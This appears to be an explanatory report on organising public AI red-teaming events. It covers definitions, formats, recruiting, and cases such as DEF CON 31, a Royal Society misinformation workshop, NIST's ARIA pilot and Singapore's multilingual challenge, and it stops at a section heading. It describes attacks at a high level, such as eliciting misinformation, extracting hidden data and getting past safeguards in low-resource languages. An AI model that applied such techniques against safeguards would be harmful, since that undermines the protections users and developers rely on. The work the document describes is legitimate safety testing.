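# Organising Public and Third-Party Red-Teaming Events for AI: Participants, Model Owners, Companies and Government

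## What a public red-teaming event is and who takes part

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. In a public red-teaming event, people from outside the developer do this to AI systems for a limited time and under set rules. An organiser, often a nonprofit, recruits them through an open call or by invitation, and the companies that own the systems agree to the test beforehand. Most events so far have tested generative AI, which produces text, images or other media in response to a written request (a prompt). Participants type prompts, look for answers that break the rules of the event, and report what they find. Such events are one form of third-party red teaming, which also includes testing done out of public view by independent testers under contract.

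### From war games to chatbots

The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming* traces the term to military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending "blue" force. The practice of appointing someone to disagree is older; the Roman Catholic Church had its devil's advocates. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It sorts the established methods into three families. In alternative analysis, someone builds the strongest possible case against the prevailing view. In a simulation, people act out an attack or a breakdown. In a vulnerability probe, testers collect evidence of how a real system fails under extreme or hostile conditions. Public AI events consist almost entirely of vulnerability probes.

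Outsiders gained a place in this work through computer security. In the 1980s the press and governments mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on the need for stronger security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report security flaws.

With generative AI, security testers then faced a new kind of failure. The developer's own product could produce harmful content, even for an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and its remit grew to include offensive and false output. In 2022 Google DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases, OpenAI brought in experts to examine its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic asked crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide what counted as harmful. AI red teaming moved to a public event in August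 2023, when participants at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, tested models from eight developers.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Two months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the term an official meaning in the United States. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. According to the order, dedicated teams do most of this work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

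The order's definition is broader than the usual one in security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that most traditional definitions centre on imitating an attacker against an organisation's defences. Testing could meet the order's definition without any attack, and volunteers looking for stereotypes in a chatbot's answers would qualify.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records, so the definition no longer has legal force. Its opening phrase remains, almost word for word, in *AI Evaluations* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency. For its own pilot, NIST (2025) used a narrower definition, under which red teaming evaluates whether an application keeps to its guardrails when human testers prompt it adversarially or put it under stress. Organisers need to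 choose between the two definitions. Under the narrower one, a harmful answer that no guardrail covers does not count as a finding, although NIST did ask its red teamers in a questionnaire whether they had seen harmful outcomes outside the scenario.

Security professionals have a different complaint, which concerns what counts as red-teaming. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed at DEF CON in 2024 that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a language model through prompts. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much of this was routine checking that should happen before any release, and that real red teams exist to look for problems nobody has considered. The complaint has merit. Testing through a chat window cannot examine a company's staff, its procedures or the software around the model, so an organiser who advertises a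 prompt-based event as a security review is promising too much.

### How a public event differs from other tests

Suppose a developer makes an office assistant that uses a language model to draft e-mails, summarise documents and answer questions from a firm's files. One of the developer's fears is that the assistant might show an employee a salary file they have no right to see.

The maker's own staff can test for this before release. They know the design and can change it the same afternoon. But Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, repeat several criticisms of in-house work: the testers are not blind enough to what they are testing, they favour the developer's own categories of harm, and they come from too narrow a range of backgrounds. (Several of these authors work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the public exercises they describe,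 so they are not neutral on the point.)

Contracted experts supply knowledge that the maker lacks. The maker might hire a penetration tester to systematically assess what an intruder could exploit, or an employment lawyer who would recognise a discriminatory answer to a question about sick leave. The maker chooses what the experts examine and usually decides who sees their findings.

At a public red-teaming event, everyone tests the same version of the assistant, in the same configuration, within the same few hours or weeks. This makes it easier for judges to reproduce a finding and compare it with others. A standing bug bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. It has no closing date, and participants test whatever version of the assistant is on the market at the time.

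The maker can run a benchmark without testers once the questions are written. For example, it might ask the assistant 500 fixed questions about a set of sample files and count the correct answers. NIST calls this model testing and considers it easier to scale than red teaming or field testing, but warns that it cannot account for what people expect of a system or how they interact with it. This gap is wider for generative systems, because users can type anything and will use the assistant for tasks that have no benchmark.

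In a field test, a few hundred employees would do their ordinary work with the assistant for a month without trying to break it, and the maker could learn how often salary files leak in practice. Red teaming does not measure that rate. If thirty participants extract a salary file in one afternoon, the maker knows that a leak can happen and has a record of how, but still does not know whether one will happen to a customer.

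A public event for the assistant could put a hundred outsiders in a room for two days. They would earn points for each valid finding on a set of defined tasks, including the salary file. Security people call this format capture-the-flag.

### The parties and what each supplies

The organiser designs and runs the event. It writes the rules and tasks, finds the other parties and is responsible for the final report. Humane Intelligence has been the organiser of most of the events below, alone or with partners.

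Participants need not be specialists; they contribute time, attention and knowledge of their own lives and professions. UNESCO's (2025) playbook, which builds on work with Humane Intelligence, presents red teaming as an accessible way to expose stereotypes, bias and other harms. According to NIST, experts can imitate malicious users and bring out narrow, targeted harms, while members of the public can gather large amounts of data on systemic or diffuse harms. A mixed group should therefore improve coverage, which is the share of a system's possible failures, users and settings that the testing has examined.

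Model owners are the companies or groups that offer a model, or an application such as the office assistant, for testing. They give free access but keep ownership, although people in the field speak of "donated" models. Owners also supply documentation and, if the event is to lead to changes, staff who can act on the findings.

The platform provider runs the software that connects participants to the targets and records every exchange. This may be an interface built for the event or an existing tool. At DEF CON in 2024, participants used Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

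A government agency can contribute public standing, technical standards and a reason for companies to take part. In May 2023, the White House announced that leading developers would join a public red-teaming event at DEF CON that summer. Agencies can also get access to models without public involvement. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the federal government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release.

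Funders pay for staff, venue, computing, travel and prizes. Judges decide which submissions are valid, which is called adjudication. The workload is easy to underestimate. CSET reports that the judges at DEF CON in 2024 worked all weekend to evaluate each report by hand. One organisation can hold several of these roles. In Singapore, for example, a government agency was also a co-organiser.

### The steps of an event

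Singh and colleagues reduce generative AI red teaming to four steps: gathering critical thinkers, giving them access, inviting them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analysing the evidence. A public event needs more than these steps because the participants are outsiders testing a system that belongs to someone else.

1. The organiser settles the purpose of the event and who will use the results.
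2. It selects the risks to test and defines a violative outcome for each target, meaning an output or action that breaks a rule of the event.
3. Model owners apply or accept an invitation, and the organiser decides which systems to admit.
4. The parties agree terms on access, confidentiality and publication. These should include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and keep to the rules.
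5. The organiser recruits participants. It may hold a qualifier, a first round, usually online, whose results decide who enters the next.
6. The platform provider connects the fixed version of each target and rehearses with the organiser.
7. Participants receive a briefing, test the targets and submit flaw reports, which are structured accounts of a failure with the evidence needed to reproduce and assess it.
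8. Judges accept or reject each submission.
9. The organiser passes valid findings to the model owners, who get time to respond.
10. The organiser publishes a report and, where the terms allow, the data. After the 2023 DEF CON event the data went into an open dataset, which in turn became the basis of a bug bounty programme.

In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. Model owners sometimes drop out after recruitment has begun, and judges often have to refine a definition once they see real submissions.

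### NIST, ARIA and AI 600-1

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It develops test methods and technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that organisations can use to build evaluations that fit their own objectives. The draft is open for public comment until October 6, 2026.

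ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST research programme that began in spring 2024. It pairs people with AI applications in scenarios that centre on specific risks. Testing takes place at three levels: model testing with a prepared set of prompts, red teaming, and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The scenarios were harmless stand-ins. In one, red teamers tried to make an application reveal the plot of a television series, which NIST used as a substitute for private, proprietary or dangerous information. The scenario alone cannot test the assumption that an application that protects spoilers badly also protects personal data badly. In September 2026 NIST followed up with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of this type of evaluation.

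AI 600-1 is the document number of NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Both are voluntary guidance. The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident false statements, breaches of data privacy and harmful bias, and suggests actions to address them. Event organisers use it as a risk taxonomy, a list of defined categories for setting tasks and sorting findings, although it was not written for that purpose. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that popular typologies are too general to apply directly in most engagements. Participants in the 2024 CAMLIS exercise therefore had to judge the taxonomy's usefulness as well as attack the targets.

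### The main events

CAMLIS, in the table below, is the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

| Event | Date | Place | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI red team event, DEF CON 31 | August 2023 | Las Vegas | AI Village, Humane Intelligence, SeedAI |
| Generative Red Team 2, DEF CON 32 | August 2024 | Las Vegas | AI Village |
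| ARIA pilot red-teaming exercise | September–October 2024 | Online, for US residents | Humane Intelligence with NIST |
| CAMLIS 2024 exercise | October 24–26, 2024 | In person, at the CAMLIS conference | Humane Intelligence with an undisclosed US government partner |
| Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge | Late 2024 | In person and online, nine countries | IMDA and Humane Intelligence |

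## Deciding what the event is for and which format serves it

An organiser has to decide what the event should produce before it books a venue or approaches a company. Organisers have pursued five main purposes: finding failures that nobody knew about, comparing systems, testing a risk taxonomy, informing policy and teaching the public. These purposes require conflicting choices of tasks, participants and event length, but organisers still tend to announce several at once, as they did for the 2023 challenge at DEF CON.

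### What each purpose requires

People who search for unknown failures need time and freedom. If the organiser gives them a list of failures, they will mostly find what is on the list. An open-ended flaw hunt gives them a system, a description of what it should and should not do, and someone to report to. Hackers at a DEF CON device lab already examined medical devices this way, looking for any vulnerability and telling the manufacturer before anyone else. Sven Cattell, who founded the hacker and data-science community AI Village, describes the lab in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* and contrasts it with the more structured contest he built for AI.

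DEF CON added a flaw hunt for a language model in August 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from OLMo's safety programme paid cash for reports that showed a need to change the model's documentation. The weakness of an open hunt is that nobody controls what people test. If fifty participants examine a model's legal advice and none examine its medical advice, the organiser learns nothing about the medical advice.

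Comparing systems requires much tighter control. Every system has to face the same tasks and a similar amount of effort, and someone has to count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. A long online competition comes closest to this. Gray Swan (2025), which hosts such contests, ran one for a month in spring 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Participants tried to elicit 44 specified harmful behaviours from 22 language models set up as agents, meaning systems that carry out actions as well as answer questions. By the host's own count, 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. This 3.4% success rate is an average over very different models and behaviours, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. A comparison needs at least a fixed list of behaviours and a count of attempts, and few shorter events have either.

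A contest is a poor substitute for a benchmark because red teamers change their approach whenever it stops working, so two systems rarely face the same test. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking.

To test a risk taxonomy, the organiser writes tasks for each category and looks for problems with the categories, such as findings that fit two of them or none. Capture-the-flag suits this purpose because each task can represent one category. The organiser also has to ask participants what they thought of the categories, as the CAMLIS exercise did. Otherwise a category with few findings is hard to interpret, since the system may have resisted well or the task may have confused participants.

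An event meant to inform policy needs to address a question that an official or legislator has to decide, and report its findings before they decide it. It can rely on less data than a comparison needs, because one reproducible failure is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail.

An event meant to teach the public needs short sessions in which participants succeed early. This conflicts with searching for unknown failures, because developers rarely learn anything new from a task that a beginner can finish in ten minutes.

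### The Generative Red Team Challenge of 2023

The challenge at DEF CON 31 started as a way to teach. At the previous year's conference, Cattell had let visitors try to break image generators at a demonstration table. Machine-learning security is hard to enter because it requires knowledge of two difficult fields, but he saw that a few minutes of play made people curious about it. He planned a larger event, initially for image models, but later dropped images because they have a stronger psychological impact than text.

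By the end of January 2023, Cattell and his colleagues had decided to cancel the event. People had been posting ChatGPT's failures online since its release in November 2022, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw a group of hackers offering to test models as more of the same. Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that works for wider access to AI, revived the project. In March they held a trial with 30 Houston Community College students at the SXSW festival. The companies' interest grew after that, helped by support from the White House. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, led the design of the tasks.

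The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI over two and a half days in August 2023. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Participants included 220 community college students and others from organisations rarely involved in the early stages of a technology. They exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, slightly fewer than the 165,000 messages in the headline.

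Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, presented in random order. The tasks included getting the model to make an arithmetic mistake, assert that an invented place existed, give false information about a political event, or claim that people of a certain group were worth less than others. The tasks followed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for protecting the public. Independent judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. The organisers had a therapist on call in case a model's output upset someone, but nobody asked for help.

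On these figures, the average participant held almost eight conversations, with a little over six minutes for each. That is enough time to try an idea, but hardly enough to investigate why it worked. Cattell also found that conversations averaged 10.29 turns, while those that led to an accepted submission averaged 8.68. He advises future organisers to limit turns in the easier or more objective tasks, so that participants try several approaches instead of persisting with one.

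The organisers published a transparency report in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary and key findings. The report grouped the tasks under factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, and came to three main conclusions:

- The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from the ordinary craft of writing good prompts. A developer therefore cannot simply block them without also getting in the way of legitimate users.
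- People talk to a chatbot more conversationally than they use a search engine, and they volunteer preferences and personal details. An innocent user can therefore steer a model by accident towards the answer they want to hear.
- The models did not radicalise users who entered aggressive content. Mostly they matched the harmfulness of the request, which can still reinforce a person's views, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

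The conclusion about radicalisation is the weakest, because radicalisation takes weeks or months and these conversations lasted minutes, with contestants who were trying to score points. The conclusion about accidental steering depends on how people normally phrase things, so it also generalises from contestants to ordinary users, though less far.

The report does not rank the eight suppliers. During the negotiations the organisers had agreed to keep the models anonymous, and the published data carries no vendor labels. A ranking would have meant little anyway, because some suppliers provided research models with little safety training while others provided complete services with extra filters. The report also does not claim to settle how common such failures are, as ITPro Today noted in *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. It is not fully independent,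 because its five writers came from the organisers' side and from Cohere and Google, which both supplied models, and all the design partners saw the text before publication.

All these results concern text chatbots from the summer of 2023, which their makers have long since replaced, so they are not evidence about any system on sale in 2026. They remain useful as a record of how the format performed.

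The event worked best as a way to teach. About 2,500 people queued on the first day. One participant told Singh and colleagues that many of her peers planned to return to college and work on generative models. A security practitioner thought that people who had made a model say whatever they liked would trust it less afterwards. These are impressions from people who chose to attend, and nobody seems to have measured what the participants learned.

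*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reported that the organisers also shared the data with policymakers in the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. As a test of a taxonomy, the event showed that designers can turn five broad principles into 21 workable tasks, but not whether those principles cover the right harms. The tasks named the failures in advance, which hindered the search for unknown ones, and anonymity prevented a public comparison of suppliers.

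AI Village accepted part of this criticism in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, which says that single examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model. For the 2024 event, it asked for documented reports instead. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes that event as less flashy and more procedural.

### Forty scientists and one model

On 25 October 2023, two months after DEF CON, Humane Intelligence ran a very different event with the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* describes a two-hour workshop in which 40 postgraduates in health and climate science tested only Meta's Llama 2, and only for its capacity to produce scientific misinformation.

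The organisers wrote the tasks with an advisory group of health and climate scientists. The group suggested topics that have been studied but that the public understands poorly or experts still dispute, because a model is more likely to make mistakes on them. Each participant played two of four roles in turn. The "Good Samaritan" spreads false information with good intentions, the "profiteer" wants to sell something, the "attention hacker" enjoys causing disruption, and the "coordinated influence operator" runs a campaign. The roles let the organisers ask whether a well-meaning user would run into the same failures as a malicious one.

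Participants submitted more than 260 responses, and most contained apparent misinformation. The safeguards generally held against familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change. They did worse on specialised topics, where the students' own knowledge helped them find gaps. The model cast doubt on settled science, such as the human contribution to rising carbon dioxide, and understated the uncertainty about questions that are still open. In answer to a plain request for information, it denied that long COVID existed. Its tone throughout was confident and scholarly, and a reader without training might easily believe it.

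The main strength of an expert workshop is that participants know the science well enough to see when a fluent answer is wrong. A general crowd would probably have missed some of these errors. The results are narrow, however, because all the participants lived in or near London, none had been trained in writing adversarial prompts, and the scientific consensus was fairly stable at the time, unlike in the first weeks of a pandemic. The number of submissions also cannot be used as a failure rate, since participants sent in the answers they considered faulty.

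The Royal Society surveyed participants before and after the workshop. They left more confident about using language models in their own research and less concerned about scientific misinformation in their fields, even though they had just spent two hours producing it. They may have learned to recognise misinformation, or they may just have grown comfortable with the tool. Organisers who want to teach caution therefore can't assume that a red-teaming event will do so.

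### What outsiders add

The best argument for public events is that developers' staff lack some of the experience they need to recognise harm. Cattell had this problem during a second trial at Howard University in July 2023, when he could not grade several submissions because he did not have the cultural background to judge them.

Language widens the gap. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) says Singapore held its 2024 challenge because existing red teaming was mostly Western-focused. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) includes a comparison in which participants needed 1.09 hours to get past a system's protection in English and no time in Khmer. A red team working only in English could have rated that system fairly secure. IMDA links the difference to the smaller amount of training data in some languages and plans a detailed report for later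 in 2026.

Some failures can happen without an attacker. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes an open contest that collects prompts which look harmless but can lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. The contest aims to catch rare problems that standard testing may overlook. Its second round involved communities in Sub-Saharan Africa. People who use different expressions and know different stereotypes are more likely to come across such problems.

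A related argument is that users should help decide what counts as harm. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a broad range of people must continuously define safety, and that she had helped organise a public competition for this reason. Whether an event gives users this role depends on who writes the tasks. In the Nibbler challenge, participants labelled images as harmful. At DEF CON 31, participants worked within categories set by the organisers, the companies, the White House and civil society groups, a wider group than any single developer's staff.

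The third argument, that public events help small firms which have no red team, is plausible but has little evidence behind it. A company with twelve employees cannot hire experts in five languages. AI Village has published deployment scripts so that anyone can run a similar event, and designed its newer software to work over a mobile connection. But the suppliers at DEF CON 31 included Google and OpenAI, which already did their own red teaming. A small firm also needs someone to sort through the findings and repair the system afterwards, which an event does not provide.

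### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University warn that much talk of red teaming verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them safer. They examined six exercises (five by developers on their own models, and the DEF CON challenge) and reviewed 104 research papers. They consider red teaming useful but object to companies and regulators presenting it as the answer to every risk.

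Some of the exercises studied had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers hope that broad instructions will lead testers to explore many kinds of risk, but when time is short, testers may keep returning to whatever is easiest to break and leave the difficult risks untested. Only half of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples, the repairs were often impossible to check, and no developer decided against releasing its model.

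This criticism is partly fair for public events such as DEF CON 31. The individual tasks there had defined outcomes, but the purpose of the event as a whole was vague. The organisers wanted to understand risks at scale, include neglected communities, support policy and introduce people to the field, but they set no measure for judging afterwards whether the event had succeeded.

The criticism about time is also fair, although Feffer and colleagues are wrong that testers at live events could complete only a single task. The organisers let participants attempt as many of the 21 tasks as they could. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because people collecting points against the clock have an incentive to do the easy tasks first. Cattell's proposed limit on turns would push participants to vary their approach within a task, but not to choose a harder one. To achieve that, an organiser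 has to reward difficult or unusual findings more, or give people more time. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that combined a large crowd with open instructions and generous resources. The 2024 flaw hunt and the month-long online contests have since come closer.

The fact that no model was held back is weaker evidence. Five of the six exercises are known because a developer described them when discussing a model it had released or written about, so a model that failed and was never released would be unlikely to appear in the sample. The organiser of a public event also has no power to stop a release.

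Feffer and colleagues also report that, in all six cases, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. They conclude that it belongs alongside other evaluations, and they list questions for anyone planning an exercise. Several are worth answering in writing before an organiser goes any further: what would count as success, whether participants have the same resources as the adversary they are standing in for, and who will fix the problems and check the fixes.

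### A public that tests what others have built

Singh and colleagues object that public events limit people to evaluating systems that companies have already built, and give them no influence over systems still in development. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that produced the study with the research institute Data & Society, had itself helped to host the DEF CON challenge.

Their interviews offer some practical support for the argument. One interviewee explained that findings may lead to fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) but would not justify retraining a large model at a cost of millions of dollars. The most expensive decisions are therefore final by the time the public sees a system. Another interviewee, who had tested a model for a developer, could not find out what happened to his feedback, apart from a remark that the company might use the prompts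 to update its safety filters. A community college student at DEF CON approved of opening up AI development but feared that the companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing generous.

The organisers have answers to this. One told Singh and colleagues, under a pseudonym, that the public does not want to take part in the details of design but wants protection, which red teamers can provide. Chowdhury said that Humane Intelligence had led the task design "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society organisations. The transparency report adds that in closed testing, the people who create a model also define and carry out the checks on it, so an outside event is at least a step towards independent oversight.

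The reply about protection holds only if someone fixes the faults participants find, and neither the press release nor the published key findings record which faults the eight companies corrected. Chowdhury's reply is stronger because it answers the charge that companies alone decide what to test, though it does not answer the charge about timing.

Singh and colleagues are right about the limits of the format, and an organiser cannot remove them by running the event better. Participants in a weekend of testing don't get to decide whether a company should build a system or what data it should use. The objection is therefore most damaging to events whose organisers promise that kind of influence. Carson, for example, said that all Americans "need a say" in what AI means for their communities. To give participants more influence, an organiser can let them help write the tasks, seek access to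 a pre-release version of the system, and get the company to report back on each accepted finding.

Participants can also contribute only so much in their first hour. Someone who attended a community event in Tulsa told the researchers that most people there were beginners and that the programme overwhelmed them. Singh and colleagues regard public education as a real benefit of these events. If education is the purpose, the organiser should plan for beginners from the start and not count on them to produce findings for developers.

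### Matching the purpose to the format

An organiser with several purposes should rank them and choose the format that best serves the most important one. The organiser can then add elements that don't interfere with that purpose, such as a public demonstration alongside an expert workshop. If two purposes conflict, two small events will usually work better than one large one.

| Main purpose | Format that suits it | What it needs | What the organiser gives up |
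|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown failures | Open-ended flaw hunt, or a small expert workshop if the failures take specialist knowledge to recognise | Broad rules, ample time, judges who can assess unexpected reports | Even coverage and comparable results |
| Comparing systems | Long online competition | Identical tasks, equivalent configurations, a count of all attempts, owners' consent to publish results by system | Failures outside the task list |
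| Testing a risk taxonomy | Capture-the-flag with tasks for every category | Questions to participants and judges about categories that overlap or do not fit | Depth within each category |
| Informing policy | Small expert workshop on one question | A decision that is still open, and results before its date | Breadth, and any estimate of how common a failure is |
| Teaching the public | Capture-the-flag in short sessions | Easy first tasks, people on hand to explain, a survey before and after | Most findings that would be new to a developer |

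## Recruiting and selecting participants

Once an organiser has settled on a purpose and a format, it has to decide who may enter, where to find participants, whom to choose if too many apply, how to prepare them and what to give them in return. These decisions affect the findings because people mostly look for the kinds of failure they already know about.

### Eligibility and conflicts of interest

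Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could enrol in the 2024 qualifier for NIST's ARIA pilot. Kennedy and colleagues explain that the organisers kept the criteria as permissive as possible to recruit a diverse red team and bring the public into AI governance.

A minimum age of 18 means the organiser does not need parents' consent, and it keeps minors away from disturbing output. But nobody at the event will then use a chatbot the way a fifteen-year-old does, which is a serious gap if the target is a homework helper. A residence requirement suits an event backed by a national agency, but where people live indicates little about what they know. The ARIA qualifier, for example, was open to US residents, including people who had just arrived, but not to Americans living abroad.

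Conflicts of interest are harder to settle with a rule. Singh and colleagues point out that an auditor must have no conflict of interest with the audited organisation, whereas red teaming is often considered successful only if it improves the target. Red teamers therefore cannot be indifferent to the owner's interests, but they need independence of mind, the freedom to reach conclusions the owner will dislike. Organisers cannot test for this with an entry form, but they can at least ask entrants whether they work for a model owner or a competitor, and assign those who do to other targets.

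Organisers can hide the models' identities from testers. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, the research programme AI Singapore helped choose the country's testers and also owned one of the four models. The organisers gave the models codenames so that testers could not easily favour AI Singapore's model.

The organisers of the Singapore challenge took more of a risk with the judging. According to the University of Tokyo, each national delegation had five testers and a sixth member who graded submissions, and the delegations competed for team prizes. People affiliated with IMDA scored the English submissions, according to the agency's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In the other languages, each country's annotator graded their own compatriots. The annotators' work was later reviewed, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. An organiser who cannot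 find a neutral judge who knows the language should at least drop the team prize.

### Where to look for people

An open call costs little and gives everyone the same formal chance. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, the call for the ARIA qualifier was open until 9 September, and Humane Intelligence wanted people with a variety of backgrounds, not just coders. But a call reported in technology news mostly reaches people who are already interested in technology. A housing lawyer who has never heard of red teaming is unlikely to see it, or to think it is meant for her.

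Potential participants are already present at a conference, but all of them chose to attend it. The organisers at DEF CON 31 looked beyond the usual audience. Writing as a White House official, Mislove (2023) reports in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that participants included people from community organisations and 16 community colleges.

Partner institutions can reach people who would ignore an open call and can vouch for their skills, but they choose from the people they know. IMDA describes the experts it invited in 2024 as primarily specialists in culture and language, not in AI. Yet Japan's six delegates came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Some of them may well have been linguists, but an organiser who asks AI institutes for cultural experts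 is likely to get many AI specialists.

### What different participants notice

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant whether she will be paid during six weeks off for an operation. The assistant replies that the law entitles her to four weeks' pay, names a colleague who recently got six, and offers to tell her manager.

A security specialist would see that the assistant has opened a personnel file this employee has no right to read, and want to know what else it can open. An AI researcher would ask the same question twenty more times in slightly different words to find out whether the leak happens consistently, and perhaps whether the fault lies in the model or in the software that searches the firm's files. A lawyer would recognise that the four-week entitlement does not exist, and worry about the offer to tell a manager about someone's health. A policymaker might ask who has to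 report such a failure, and whether any authority would hear about it if a hundred firms used the same assistant. An ordinary user would be the most likely to say she believed the answer, because it was polite and specific and she had no reason to check it.

Specialists would also miss problems outside their field. A security specialist may accept an invented law because it sounds right, and a lawyer may assume that a colleague's leave was public knowledge.

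The practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed talked about expertise in AI, in a professional domain and in a culture, but disagreed about how much weight each deserves. One complained that people discussing red teaming do not respect expertise in testing, and that large developers' contractors recruit people "off the street" whose results nobody has reason to trust. A physician who also works on machine learning stressed domain expertise instead. She had read many papers in which models did well on medical exam questions, which she thought do not reflect the practice of medicine. In other papers, she found that the basic task made no sense because no domain expert had helped to design it.

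Both complaints are reasonable. Someone without testing skills may never produce the failure, and someone without domain knowledge may produce it without noticing. Singh and colleagues add that testers who know too little about models don't know where to begin, while those who know a great deal can become complacent and keep looking for types of failure they already know.

Beginners sometimes do surprisingly well. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* describes a cybersecurity student who took first place on the DEF CON scoreboard, at least for a while, in what he said was his first contact with AI. *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post by an ARIA finalist with a doctorate in the humanities, attributes some of the group's success to skill in rhetoric. Both accounts are about people who succeeded, however, and nobody has collected accounts of beginners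 who found nothing.

Participants may neglect whole categories of risk if an organiser leaves the mix of backgrounds to chance. At DEF CON 31, a hacker conference, the most popular task was extracting a hidden credit card number. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,350 conversations about this task, compared with 435 about false statements of US law, 414 about differences between languages and 275 about citizens' rights. This suggests that participants' backgrounds influenced their choices, but points and difficulty did too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of background.

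Cultural knowledge is the hardest kind to replace. During the Singapore challenge, the Thai team gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model accepted it. Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A tester who did not speak Thai would have missed the error because the answer was fluent.

### The ARIA qualifier

Humane Intelligence ran the qualifier online, in partnership with NIST, in September and October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues call it the first AI red-teaming event open to all residents of the country. Besides the general call, the organisers invited AI researchers and practitioners, cybersecurity professionals, data scientists, ethicists, legal professionals, software engineers, policymakers and regulators. They enrolled 457 people. *Red Teaming 2* gives the number as over 500, which may include people who signed up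 but never started.

Participants tested three language models in three scenarios, trying to produce as many violations as possible. They sought harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told them to study the "redlines", written definitions of safe and unsafe behaviour for each application, and encouraged them to test the scenarios several times. In the meal scenario, for example, one failure to look for was a recipe containing an allergen the user had declared.

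The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to the in-person exercise at CAMLIS in late October. That is 6.6% of those enrolled.

The qualifier was a cheap and transparent way to choose 30 people from several hundred, and it showed that the finalists could make a model fail. But a contest that runs for weeks and rewards the largest number of violative outcomes favours people with free evenings. Someone with two jobs and a small child might find failures just as quickly but have fewer hours to look for them. The qualifier also tested a different skill from the one the next round needed. Getting a chatbot to give away the end of a television series is some evidence of skill with prompts, but the finalists went on to test office software and judge whether a risk taxonomy was useful. A participant with a modest score might have been better at judging the taxonomy.

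Kennedy and colleagues report that the top 30 came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. They do not break down either the 457 or the 30 by profession, so readers cannot tell whether the scoring favoured some professions over others.

### Singapore: language and culture as the qualification

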